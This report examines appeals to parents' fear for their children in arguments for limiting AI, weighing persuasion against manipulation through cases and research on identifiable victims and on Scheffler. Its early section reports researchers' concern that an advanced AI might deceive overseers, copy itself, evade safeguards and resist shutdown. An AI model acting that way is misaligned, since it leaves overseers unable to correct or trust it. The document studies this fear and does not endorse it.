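# Appeals to children and parental love in AI extinction advocacy

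## The claim that today's children may not grow up

Some people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) say it could kill everyone soon enough that children now alive would never grow up. The claim has appeared in a magazine essay and a feature documentary, and since September 2026 frightened parents outside the AI industry have been voicing it to reporters. In this report, "the appeal" means any argument for limiting AI that rests on the danger that AI will kill children now alive before they grow up. People who make the appeal think they are telling the truth about the stakes in terms anyone can picture, while critics think it exploits parents' protective feelings.

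This danger comes from superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost every mental task. No company has announced one, though the largest developers are trying to build one. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the most advanced systems became much better within a single year at working on their own, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

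The usual explanation of why such a system might kill people starts from how engineers make it. They train a model on enormous quantities of data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* (2026) describes a documentary in which several researchers acknowledge that even the creators cannot fully explain how parts of the result work. Training may therefore leave a system with aims slightly different from the ones its makers wanted, and this may go unnoticed while the system is weak. (The effort to make a system's aims match its makers' intentions is called alignment.) A far more capable system with the wrong aims would have a reason to stop people from switching it off and to gather money, computers and energy, since almost any aim is easier to reach with them. Axios reports that researchers worry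 a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself, evade safeguards and resist a shutdown.

In the documentary, Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, a research group, compares people with ants to argue that AI could kill people without hating them. Nobody hates ants, Leahy says, but people who need a road will pave over an anthill in the way: "well, sucks for the ant."

Those who accept this argument also doubt that people could correct course halfway through. They think AI that improves AI might advance faster than people can understand it, leaving little time to notice mistakes, and that people might not survive the first serious one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known people predicting extinction, wrote in 2023 that with superhuman intelligence "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead." Others who fear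 a loss of control make less sweeping predictions. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and writes that in that event "most people could die." Many technologists reject the argument or think the benefits of AI outweigh the danger.

Much of the dispute over the appeal is about whether it persuades parents or manipulates them. Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh, while manipulation influences them by misleading them or bypassing their judgment. Both can involve strong feeling. A doctor who shows a smoker a scan of his damaged lung will probably frighten him, but the scan is evidence, and the smoker can take it to another doctor. It would be manipulation if the doctor faked the scan, or used a real one to rush the smoker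 into signing for an expensive treatment while he was still shaken. A message about children that frightens parents could likewise be either, depending on whether it is accurate and whether it leaves them able to think.

### What the claim assumes

"Your child may not grow up" is a short sentence, and most of the argument for it goes unspoken. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Somebody builds superintelligence before a given child is an adult.
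2. The superintelligence kills everyone.
3. The child is among the dead.
4. So the listener should act to stop or limit AI.

The first step is a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, so what it implies about a child's chance of growing up depends on the child's age. A four-year-old in 2026 turns eighteen in 2040, while a sixteen-year-old does so in 2028. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive in the late 2030s should fear that the younger child won't reach adulthood, but hardly fear this for the older one, although both would die if the second step held. An AI system might also exist for years before it could kill anybody, which would give children more time to grow up.

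The second step follows only if the prediction is that everyone will die. Christiano's prediction that "most people could die" is horrifying, but it is a weaker claim. A forecast that AI will go badly in some unspecified way is weaker still, since it might mean mass unemployment or a dictatorship, and children would still grow up under either.

If everyone dies, the child dies too, so the third step adds nothing logically to the second. But it provides most of the appeal's emotional force, because it shifts attention from eight billion people to one child whom the listener puts to bed at night. People who disagree about the appeal largely disagree about whether this shift helps listeners understand what the second step means or stops them from examining it.

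The fourth, practical step depends on two claims that the first three do not establish, that the listener can do something to lower the risk and that doing it would be worth the downsides. The proposed actions range from writing to a member of Congress to supporting a worldwide ban on training large models. A person could accept every earlier step and still reject this one, for instance because a ban seems unenforceable. Some of the optimists in the documentary argue that slowing AI would itself cause deaths, because disease, hunger and environmental collapse would kill millions of people whom AI could save. Presumably many of those people would be children.

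Since the first two steps are both uncertain, the chance that a particular child dies in this way is a product:

chance of death before adulthood = (chance that superintelligence arrives in time) × (chance that, having arrived, it kills everyone before the child is grown)

If, for illustration, the first chance is 50 percent and the second is 20 percent, the product is 10 percent. A parent who believed those figures could honestly say both "my child may not grow up" and "my child will probably be fine". A parent who put both chances at 95 percent would get about 90 percent, and might also say "my child may not grow up". "I don't expect my child to grow up" is a much stronger statement, because it puts the chance that the child won't grow up above one half, and "your child will die" presents the death as certain. All three strengths of wording occur in the cases below, and people who retell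 a claim often change it from one to another.

### Who is speaking, and whose child it is

The appeal comes in three versions, which differ in what they ask of the listener.

In parental testimony, speakers describe fear for their own children. Strictly, this reports only the speaker's state of mind, and it is true if the speaker is afraid. Its value as evidence about AI depends on what the speaker knows. An alignment researcher's fear is some evidence about the technology, because the researcher has seen things that outsiders have not. The fear of a parent who has just read a frightening post is also real, but it adds little to the evidence in the post.

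In the own-child appeal, a speaker asks listeners to think of their own children. The appeal adds no new facts about AI. Because it relies on listeners to picture a particular child, it affects the mother of a toddler much more than someone who has no children.

The innocent-children appeal presents children in general as victims who had no say. It adds to the forecast a moral claim that it is wrong to impose a deadly risk on people who never agreed to it. Most adults never agreed to it either, but unlike small children, they can vote, protest and change jobs, so the complaint about consent is clearest when the victims are children.

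All three differ from another complaint that often appears beside them, that chatbots and other AI products are harming children now. A typical opinion piece in Fortune (2025) argues that parents, having watched social media take children's attention, should worry that AI will take "their cognition", meaning their habit of thinking for themselves. Children live through this kind of harm, and researchers can study it in those who use the products today. A government could respond with age limits or rules on product design without addressing the race towards superintelligence. A parent can hold either worry without the other, but the two are expressed in similar language, and "protect our children" can refer to both.

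### A lost tooth in TIME

Yudkowsky set the pattern in an essay for TIME magazine in March 2023. That month an open letter had asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, which Yudkowsky thought was far too short. He argued that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill literally everyone, could easily take thirty years. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if that was necessary to stop such training. The essay soon came up at a White House press briefing.

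In the essay, Yudkowsky quotes a message from his partner, who had watched GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, do startlingly well on standardised tests on the same day that a little girl named Nina lost a tooth. He writes that when the people closest to the subject are talking about a daughter's first lost tooth and thinking that she will not get the chance to grow up, the time for political manoeuvring over a six-month pause has passed. Later, after listing drastic measures, he writes that if governments adopted them, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened, and that now there was a chance that "maybe Nina will live."

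So far this is unguarded parental testimony, but in the same passage it becomes an own-child appeal. Yudkowsky argues that so large a demand can only succeed if policymakers realise that carrying on as usual means "their own kids are going to die too." He is unusually open that the thought of their own children is what would have to move politicians. He is also addressing a small group of people with power over the outcome, so the fourth step, the call to act, has a definite meaning for them. Near the end, he makes the innocent-children appeal, writing that if the work goes ahead, the dead will include children "who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong."

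The essay's wording is at the strongest of the three levels throughout. Yudkowsky writes that policymakers' children are "going to" die unless governments change course. He believed this, and he thought people hearing of the danger for the first time deserved to be told honestly how bad things were. The essay also gives reasons that readers can weigh, such as the argument that there would be no second attempt. But readers who think extinction is a real possibility, though well short of certain, will find that the sentence about policymakers' children claims more than they believe, and the essay offers no milder version.

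### A father-to-be and the high-school remark

Three years later the appeal reached cinemas in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026 and was released on 27 March. Daniel Roher, who had won an Academy Award for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. According to TechRepublic, Roher had tried tools such as ChatGPT, and their speed and skill both impressed and worried him. His worry grew when his wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, became pregnant with their first child. Roher describes a feeling that "the whole world was rushing into something without thinking", and in the film he tries to find out whether it is safe to have a child in such a world.

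The distributor sold *The AI Doc* on Roher's impending fatherhood. Films For Action's promotional text introduces him as "a father-to-be" who is trying to make sense of "all this AI insanity". Nonfics' review describes how Roher put himself at the centre, repeatedly cutting from the interviews to his own expressive and sometimes profane reactions. The audience therefore hears the forecasts about AI while watching an expectant father react to them. The film builds a whole feature around parental testimony, which usually takes up only a paragraph or a quotation.

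The line most viewers remembered came from Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social effects of technology. TechRepublic quotes him as saying that some people he knows in the field of AI risk "don't expect their child to make it to high school." The audience at a preview screening during Sundance reacted audibly to the remark. Splice Today's *Will AI Destroy or Save the World?* (2026) quotes it with "their children" instead of "their child" and attributes it only to "one technologist".

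Harris's claim is fairly narrow. He reports what some people he knows expect, without saying how many there are, and he does not say in that sentence that he expects it himself. These people work on AI risk, a field that attracts those who already think the risk is high. But "don't expect" is strong. American children usually start high school at about fourteen, so the parents of a baby born in 2026 must think it more likely than not that AI will have killed the child by about 2040, or by about 2030 for a child who is ten in 2026.

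Retellings soon dropped these limits on Harris's remark, which was a second-hand report about a few worried parents he knew. JoBlo's *The trailer for a new documentary about the dangers of AI* has him saying that "most people working on AI risk" think their children will not reach high school, which turns some acquaintances into a majority. In the Nonfics review, the remark becomes a blunt prediction by one of the interviewees that children born today will not reach high school. The *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* instead ends with a wish: "we want those A.I. Risk kids to see high school."

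Neither Harris nor the film-makers wrote those summaries, and it would be unfair to blame them for every careless one. But the remark is easy to exaggerate, because few people listen to a trailer closely enough to notice who is expecting what, and about whose child.

The film as a whole is less one-sided than its most famous line. After the pessimists, Roher interviews people who expect AI to cure diseases and solve other large problems, and by the end he has settled on a middle position. Peter Diamandis, who founded XPRIZE, makes an equally sweeping forecast about the same children when he says that "children born today are about to enter a period of glorious transformation." Roher also presses the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, a new father himself, who tells him that nobody can promise that everything will be fine. The film closes by recommending international coordination,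 openness from companies, legal accountability and regulation that can adapt. These recommendations are mild compared with Yudkowsky's airstrikes, and they show how little the first three steps of the argument determine the fourth.

### "Our children" on a London march

On 28 February 2026, between the festival premiere and the cinema release, protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. The march was organised by PauseAI, which has campaigned since 2023 for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI systems, with a new British group called Pull the Plug and several others. The organisers' press release, PauseAI (2026), puts the turnout at more than 300 and calls the march the largest protest yet specifically about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including the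 discussion meeting afterwards. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause.

Outside Meta's office, the march's host, whom Transformer identifies only as Lydia, led a call and response about whether the crowd trusted technology companies, given the failings of the social media era. Lydia asked whether they trusted the companies to protect people's jobs and data, and then, "Do we trust them to protect our children?" The crowd shouted "no!" each time.

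Children came third in the chant, after jobs and data, and the grievance was about what social media companies had already done. It contains no claim that AI will kill children, so it should not be counted as a case of the appeal. Pull the Plug's spokesperson made a similar complaint in the press release, saying that politicians were giving AI the power to "hurt children, and we didn't get any say in it." The complaint about having no say resembles the innocent-children appeal, but the people without a say are the adult public, and the harm comes from products already in use.

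PauseAI's leaders also spoke to the crowd about extinction, and the press release quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who likens building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. One marcher, Callum Burns-Curd, doubted that present models could do anything catastrophic but told Transformer that he "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity." Placards read "Pause AI" and "If you can't steer, don't race". In these speeches and slogans, extinction and children came up separately.

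One reason is probably the make-up of the crowd. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's global organisation, told the marchers that they had come with different concerns, including safety, labour, democracy and art. Illustrators had come because AI companies were using their work, and others because of the water and power data centres use. A parent worried about a teenager's phone and a parent worried about extinction can both join in a chant about trusting Meta with children, whereas a chant saying that the children will be dead by 2040 would have suited only some of the marchers.

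### September 2026

For three years the appeal had come mostly from people who already worked on AI risk, or from film-makers who sought them out. That changed in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’* (Queally, 2026) dates the resignation to Tuesday 8 September. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model. He wrote on X that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

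Axios counted more than 110 million views of the post within about a day. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), published a week after the resignation, includes a copy of the post showing 169 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so considerably fewer people must have read and considered it. Even so, its audience was far larger than that of a march of 300 people.

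Much of the claim's force came from colleagues who did not contradict him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the odds of this happening within ten years above 10 percent, and said the company still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that two more Anthropic safety researchers supported the account, including Joe Benton, who called it "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who was already proposing a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for his colleagues.

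The post also drew objections. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, replied to Coxon that he was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Some people suspected a marketing ploy, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and a company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is powerful. A second article in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon did not explain how the technology was slipping out of control or who had ignored the warning signs. It quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

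Lorenz is describing something close to manipulation, because fear without checkable facts leaves people little to weigh. The charge is fair when applied to Coxon's claim of negligence, since an accusation against particular companies needs specifics. It applies less well to Coxon's other claim, that people inside these companies think AI could kill everyone, because Hubinger confirmed this under his own name and gave a number.

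Coxon's opening post refers to "our lives" and does not mention children, but the warnings that followed gave a timeframe, which news organisations repeated. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), a Scripps News explainer, said in its summary on 17 September that, according to people in the industry, AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade." A child who is four now would be fourteen in ten years, and parents who read that sentence are likely to think of their own children without a campaigner prompting them.

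*Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report by Shammas (2026), opens with the story of Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three. Kinder had left her job as a researcher at Brookings, a Washington think tank, to start an organisation concerned with AI's effect on jobs. One September morning, she was reading posts from AI insiders about extinction as she walked home from taking her children to school. She stopped abruptly, a block from the doorway where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. Kinder knew the policy debate well, but she told CNN that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother", not as an expert. She said that her first task since becoming a mother had been to nurture her children "and keep them alive", as it is for any parent or any animal.

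Kinder's account can support either side of the argument. She is well informed and had presumably encountered the idea of extinction before, but she felt its meaning only when she thought of her children. Someone who favours the appeal will say that this reaction shows real understanding. A critic will point out that nothing about AI had changed between the school door and the next block, and that by her description she was responding as an animal would.

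*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of the report, describes other mothers. Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia, thought hard about climate change before deciding to have a child, but she had not considered superintelligent machines when her son was born three and a half years ago. Now the fear keeps coming back, and she feels that a small group of people is holding everyone hostage. A mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to tell her representatives that AI development should stop. Others look for support in online forums, and some wonder what it meant to bring children into this world. According to Kalaycı, these parents worry about both extinction and what AI is doing to children now.

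People disagree about how typical these parents are, and a handful of interviews could not settle the question. Kalaycı says that many people think the fear is overblown, but also reports a new poll in which 64 percent of Americans believed that AI could pose a serious threat to humanity's existence. The summary does not include the pollster's name or the question's wording. Even taken at face value, the figure counts people who think a serious threat is possible, most of whom may never have imagined their own child's death. Agreeing with a poll statement also takes much less commitment than travelling from North Carolina to Washington.

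According to Kalaycı, Kinder believes that somebody should mobilise mothers, and proposes a group along the lines of "Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk", a name that echoes Mothers Against Drunk Driving. She argues that a mother's instinct to keep her children safe is a powerful motive for action, and that AI now threatens children's lives.

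## The case that the appeal is truthful and makes the stakes concrete

Kinder sees a mother's instinct as a powerful motive for political action. Defending the appeal takes a further claim, that people who act on the instinct have a good reason and true information. The argument for this has four premises:

1. If AI kills everyone, it kills every child then alive.
2. Someone who hears "human extinction" and pictures nobody has not fully understood the words.
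3. Thinking of a particular child supplies the missing understanding and adds nothing false.
4. Love for that child is a good reason to act against the danger.

If all four premises are true, a speaker can honestly ask people to think of their children, and a listener who is moved by the thought is not making a mistake. The argument relies on a separate estimate of how likely extinction is, so someone who puts the chance at one in a billion could accept every premise and reasonably do nothing.

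Hardly anyone would dispute that if everyone dies, children die too. A speaker who really expects everyone to die therefore adds no new error to the forecast by mentioning a child.

### What the word "extinction" leaves out

The second premise has a modest reading and an ambitious one. The modest reading, which needs no psychological theory, is that a man who agrees that AI may kill everyone, but has never concluded that it may kill his daughter, has missed something that bears on what he should do. Plenty of people don't draw that conclusion, though they could at any time. Even Kinder, who knew the policy debate well, seems to have felt its force only on the walk home from school.

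On the ambitious reading, nobody understands a catastrophe without feeling something about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2023) defends something close to this in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay on genocide first published in 2007. He argues that feelings give information its meaning, and that people make little use of facts that stir no feeling in them. Death tolls evoke few images and therefore little feeling. In Rwanda, killers murdered 800,000 people in about 100 days, and United Nations reinforcements were only just arriving when the slaughter ended. The nightly news programmes of the three big American networks spent a combined 26 minutes on the genocide in Darfur in all of 2004.

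Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about nuclear war destroying whole cities, because he was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

The defence is stronger for extinction than for these cases. Most Americans who ignored Rwanda had no relatives there, so their indifference, however shameful, did not make them overlook a danger to their own families. Somebody who is numb to the deaths of eight billion people is also numb to the deaths of their own family, who are among the eight billion.

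Slovic admits that this account of genocide needs more testing. Much of the evidence for it comes from charitable giving experiments on the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more help to one described person than to a statistic. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested a minimal version of the effect. In one experiment, people gave more to a housing charity when its letter said it had already selected a needy family than when the letter said it would select one. Neither letter gave any information about the family.

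Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested whether people give more when they know who they are helping. They told 247 students in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless somebody raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a drug. Some students learned nothing else about the children, while others learned their ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with photographs. Students said they would give an average of 84 shekels to a single child with a name and photograph, compared with 47 to a single anonymous child. They offered the group of eight about 44 shekels with or without these details. In a smaller experiment with real money, students gave 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight. They reported more distress about the single child, but no more sympathy.

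These results would favour the own-child appeal over the innocent-children appeal, because it makes listeners think of a particular child whose name and face they know. The innocent-children appeal describes a group and names nobody, so it should gain little. Telling students that the single sick child was two years old did not raise their offers, which suggests that "today's toddlers" would be a weak phrase.

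In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for filling in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. One version was about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali at risk of starvation. Another gave facts about hunger, such as the more than three million children short of food in Malawi. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. But when the researchers first told people that individuals attract more sympathy than statistics do, gifts for Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed. In another experiment, people gave $2.38 when they saw Rokia alone and $1.43 when they saw her with the statistics.

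A defender of the appeal can say that the numbers suppressed sympathy that Rokia's situation deserved, while a critic can say that the extra generosity disappeared once people thought about it. The experiment doesn't settle this because, as Small and colleagues point out, there is no correct amount to give, and the results show only that people are inconsistent.

Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Sympathy and callousness* lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, as failed. Their best estimate of the effect was zero, and at the top of their range, the child's identity would explain 0.3 percent of the variation in giving. A team that repeated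 one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans found no advantage for the single identified child in money pledged or distress felt. Participants could pledge no more than $5 of imaginary earnings, and many pledged all of it, which may have hidden a difference. But UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the effect also failed to hold up in field experiments.

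Defenders of the appeal therefore shouldn't claim that science has shown that one child's face moves people more than a statistic. But the American replication did match Kogut and Ritov's first experiment in another respect, as people offered about as much to save one child as to save eight. Slovic's argument depends on this insensitivity to numbers, which the failed replications don't undermine, though they do cast doubt on the proposed remedy.

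The situation in these experiments is also very different from that of a parent thinking about extinction. Participants were deciding whether to give a few dollars or shekels to a stranger, and none of the experiments asked people to imagine losing their own child. The modest reading of the premise does not depend on these findings, since a parent can fail to draw an obvious conclusion whether or not photographs raise donations.

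### When an alarming description is the accurate one

Even if thinking of a child helps people understand, the appeal might still be a bad argument. Logic textbooks have often listed appeals to pity and fear as fallacies. Douglas Walton (1992) examined fifty-six cases and argued for judging each appeal on its merits. An appeal may be reasonable but inconclusive, weak and open to critical questions, or fallacious. Walton regarded fallacy as a serious charge and expected anyone making it to support it with evidence from the text and its context.

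John Deigh, in his 1995 review of Walton's *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, agrees that emotional appeals can be sound and gives a simpler reason. If a situation is alarming, an accurate description of it will use words that alarm people. A flat description would mislead, because it would "convey false ideas about the nature of the circumstances." On this view, an official who describes the possible death of everyone as "adverse outcomes from loss of control" is less accurate than a mother who says her son might not live to be ten.

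Deigh distinguishes two ways an appeal to emotion can go wrong. The emotion may be inflated, as when somebody calls a manageable risk a potential disaster, or misplaced, because its cause has no bearing on the conclusion. Deigh imagines a defence lawyer arguing against a prison sentence. If the lawyer exaggerates the client's illness, the sympathy is inflated, though illness is relevant because prison is harder on the sick. If the lawyer dwells on the hard lives of the client's ancestors, the sympathy is misplaced, and only this second argument is a fallacy of relevance.

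By this test, the appeal is relevant to the question of whether to limit AI, because the deaths of children are part of what the limits would prevent. Fear of extinction would be misplaced if a politician used it to win votes for a law about phones in schools. The fear will still be inflated if the forecast is wrong or the wording overstates the forecast. A speaker who thinks the risk is 10 percent and tells parents that their children are going to die has inflated it. But the fault is then a false statement about AI, which critics can attack without objecting to the emotion.

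Walton and Deigh disagree about how much the setting of an argument matters. Walton judged an argument by the kind of dialogue it belongs to, so the same words could be reasonable in one exchange and fallacious in another. Deigh objects that most public argument isn't part of a dialogue. People read opinion pieces and campaign leaflets by writers they will never meet, and they can still pick out the premises and ask whether they are believable. Most people who encountered the appeal before September 2026 did so in a magazine or a cinema, and Deigh's approach fits those cases better. Under his approach, the task for a reader of Yudkowsky's TIME essay is to find out whether the forecast is true.

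Part of the third premise is that thinking of a child adds nothing false. Thinking of a child could still mislead indirectly, if picturing a death made it seem more likely than the evidence warrants. But the thought does not force anyone to a particular forecast. Silverstein (2026), in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, an account of the Sundance premiere, describes three expectant fathers involved in the documentary. Roher and his co-director, Tyrell, were uneasy about raising a child in an AI-shaped future. Altman was not, and says in the film, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." Altman has a company to run and reasons to sound calm, but each man had a particular child in mind, and they disagreed about the danger.

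### A parent's reason to act

The fourth premise is that love for a child gives a parent a good reason, not just a strong urge. Most people believe that parents owe their own children care and protection that they don't owe to children in general. Philosophers call these special duties and disagree about where they come from. Some trace them to the act of bringing a helpless person into the world. Others think parents take them on by accepting the role, which would explain why adoptive parents have them too. Still others think they arise from the relationship itself. On any of these accounts, keeping the child alive is among the clearest cases of the duty.

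The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, give a reason that does not depend on duty. In Scheffler's account, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, being open to certain emotions about it, feeling that those emotions are deserved, and treating facts about it as reasons for action. The link between valuing a thing and wanting it to survive is close to a conceptual one. If a father said that he loved his son, believed that AI might well kill the boy, and saw no reason to do anything about it, people would doubt either the love or the belief.

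Scheffler also answers critics who think less of Kinder's reaction because any animal would share it. An evolutionary explanation of parental love, Scheffler writes, would not show "that it is not really love." Evolution no doubt explains why parents love their children, but it also explains human eyesight, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot really see.

However, the fourth premise does not by itself show that parents should support restraining AI. Parental love is a reason to protect a child from any threat, and for some families the nearest threat is a disease. A mother whose daughter has an incurable illness and perhaps three years to live may have as strong a reason to want faster AI research as Kinder has to want it restrained, because a pause might last longer than that. The premise gives both mothers a reason to act, but which policy they should support depends on what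 AI is likely to do.

### People with no child to picture

The own-child appeal largely does not apply to people without children. Scheffler's main argument does apply to them, but it is about how much people depend on others living after them and does not involve AI.

Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Few people would say that this didn't matter to them because they would already be dead. Most would grieve for the people they love who would still be alive. Scheffler thinks that much of their work would also come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher, or an engineer who makes bridges safer in earthquakes, might see little reason to go on. Yet people do such work now, knowing that they will probably die before most of the benefits arrive, so the point of the work depends on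 other people outliving them.

To test whether grief for loved ones explains all this, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile and no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but James still describes a world of widespread apathy, in which suicides have risen and the British government runs pornography shops to keep people interested in sex in case fertility returns. Without insisting on these details, Scheffler conjectures that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, cease to see reasons for them, and stop caring about them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, using "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people.

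Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet no government holds crisis meetings about it. But if no new people were going to be born, he argues, most of us would regard it as a catastrophe, even though those people would be strangers. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, a short essay based on the book, he concludes that "virtually everyone depends on the future existence of strangers."

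Scheffler deliberately did not centre his argument on parenthood. He accepts that children give many people a personal connection to the future, but thinks that others find one through friends who will outlive them, or through a tradition or a nation. A retired teacher with no children might expect to die in 2035, some years before she thinks superintelligence will arrive. Her situation would be much like the one in the asteroid story. Extinction in 2040 would not shorten her life, but it would kill her former pupils and leave nobody to use what she passed on. An advocate would do better to talk to her about those pupils than to ask her to imagine a son or daughter.

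All this rests on Scheffler's guesses about how people would react, which he acknowledges by claiming to speak only for himself and those who share his attitudes. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, objects that James's story combines two losses, since the present generation dies out and no other follows it. The story therefore cannot show which loss people mind more, and Hiller wants philosophers to consult social science to find out. This is a good objection to the claim that future strangers matter more to us than our own survival. But the defence of the appeal does not need that comparison, because extinction by AI would also involve both losses. It needs only the weaker claim that people without children would have something to lose besides their own lives.

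Neither line of argument relies on a moral premise about the value of future generations. In some arguments for preventing extinction, the loss is enormous because it includes everyone who would otherwise be born over thousands or millions of years. Many people reject this reasoning because they think that never being born harms nobody. They can still accept the appeal, because it concerns children who are already alive. Scheffler believes that we have obligations to our descendants, but his argument adds a reason based on what living people care about now.

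### Adults die too

An obvious objection is that the appeal is selective. If AI kills everyone, it will also kill grandparents and childless 50-year-old men, so a speaker who mentions only children seems to have chosen them for effect.

Nobody can describe eight billion deaths, so speakers have to choose examples. Their choice misleads if it gives a false idea of the whole, as it would if a charity showed only children in a famine that was mainly killing the old. Here the speaker says that everyone would die, so the listener is unlikely to conclude that adults would be safe. Children are also a reasonable example because a four-year-old who dies in 2036 loses far more years than an eighty-year-old does, and the forecast of an early date matters most to those who expected to live longest. The complaint about consent is also clearest for children.

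The complaint has some psychological support. In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, a set of ten studies with 9,187 participants, Erlandsson (2021) treats the victim's age and innocence as possible influences on helping that are distinct from identifiability. Kogut and Ritov acknowledge that the victims in their experiments were attractive young children, and that other victims might not have aroused the same emotions. So a speaker who picks a child may get a stronger reaction than the need for a concrete example would justify. A defender of the appeal has to argue that most of the difference is justified because the child has more to lose. That seems right to me where the reaction reflects the years of life at stake, but much less so where it reflects the child's attractiveness.

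### One's own child and everyone else's

The other complaint is that the own-child appeal replaces concern for humanity with concern for one's family. Scheffler gives this some support when he postpones discussing the deaths of loved ones because their horror is "so powerful" that it can make other reactions hard to notice. A father who thinks only of his son may never consider the other eight billion people.

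In many situations, putting one's own child first harms others. Parents who buy their child a place at a better school may take it from another child, and a parent who takes the last dose of a medicine for their child leaves none for another patient. But a father can't prevent extinction for his son alone, and whatever he does to prevent it helps every other child equally. Even if he acts only for his son's sake, strangers are as safe as if he had acted out of love for humanity.

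If limits on AI delay a cure, they may make a father's healthy child safer while harming other people's sick children, and concern for his own child gives him no motive to take that harm into account. The defence of the appeal is therefore strongest when the appeal introduces an argument about policy and the rest of the argument considers everyone's interests impartially. Slovic reaches a similar view about genocide. He argues that numbers without feeling fail to move people, but he does not propose to rely on feeling alone. He also calls for moral argument, and for laws and institutions that would make governments act even when the public feels nothing.

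## The case that the appeal exploits protective feeling

Critics of the appeal can agree that love gives parents a good reason to protect their children, and still object to how a speaker uses that love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics someone might try after failing to argue another person out of a plan. One is to draw her attention to something she fears about the plan, then heighten that fear to change her mind. The own-child appeal comes close to this when the listener is a parent who was content to let AI companies carry on.

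The charge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fear for one's child is among the strongest motives people have.
2. The strength of this fear does not track the evidence for the danger.
3. The speaker relies on the fear to win the listener's agreement.
4. So the influence does not run through reasons, and it is manipulation.

Suppose two campaigners each warn a father that his son may not grow up. One has good evidence of a one-in-three chance that AI will kill the boy. The other has misread the evidence about a different danger, and the real chance is one in ten thousand. The warning is true in both cases, the father can't check either forecast, and both frighten him about equally. If he joins the second campaign, he is acting on a danger that hardly exists, and he can't tell this from his own experience. A critic can make this point without doubting either campaigner's sincerity.

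### Where the argument is open to objection

Parents care intensely about their children's safety, but they feel it most when the danger is close. Many drive their children to school every morning without thinking about crashes. Coxon's post had well over 100 million views, and most of the parents who saw it presumably went on with their day. Critics can answer that the appeal is meant to overcome this calm by making parents picture a child's empty bed when they hear a forecast about the 2030s.

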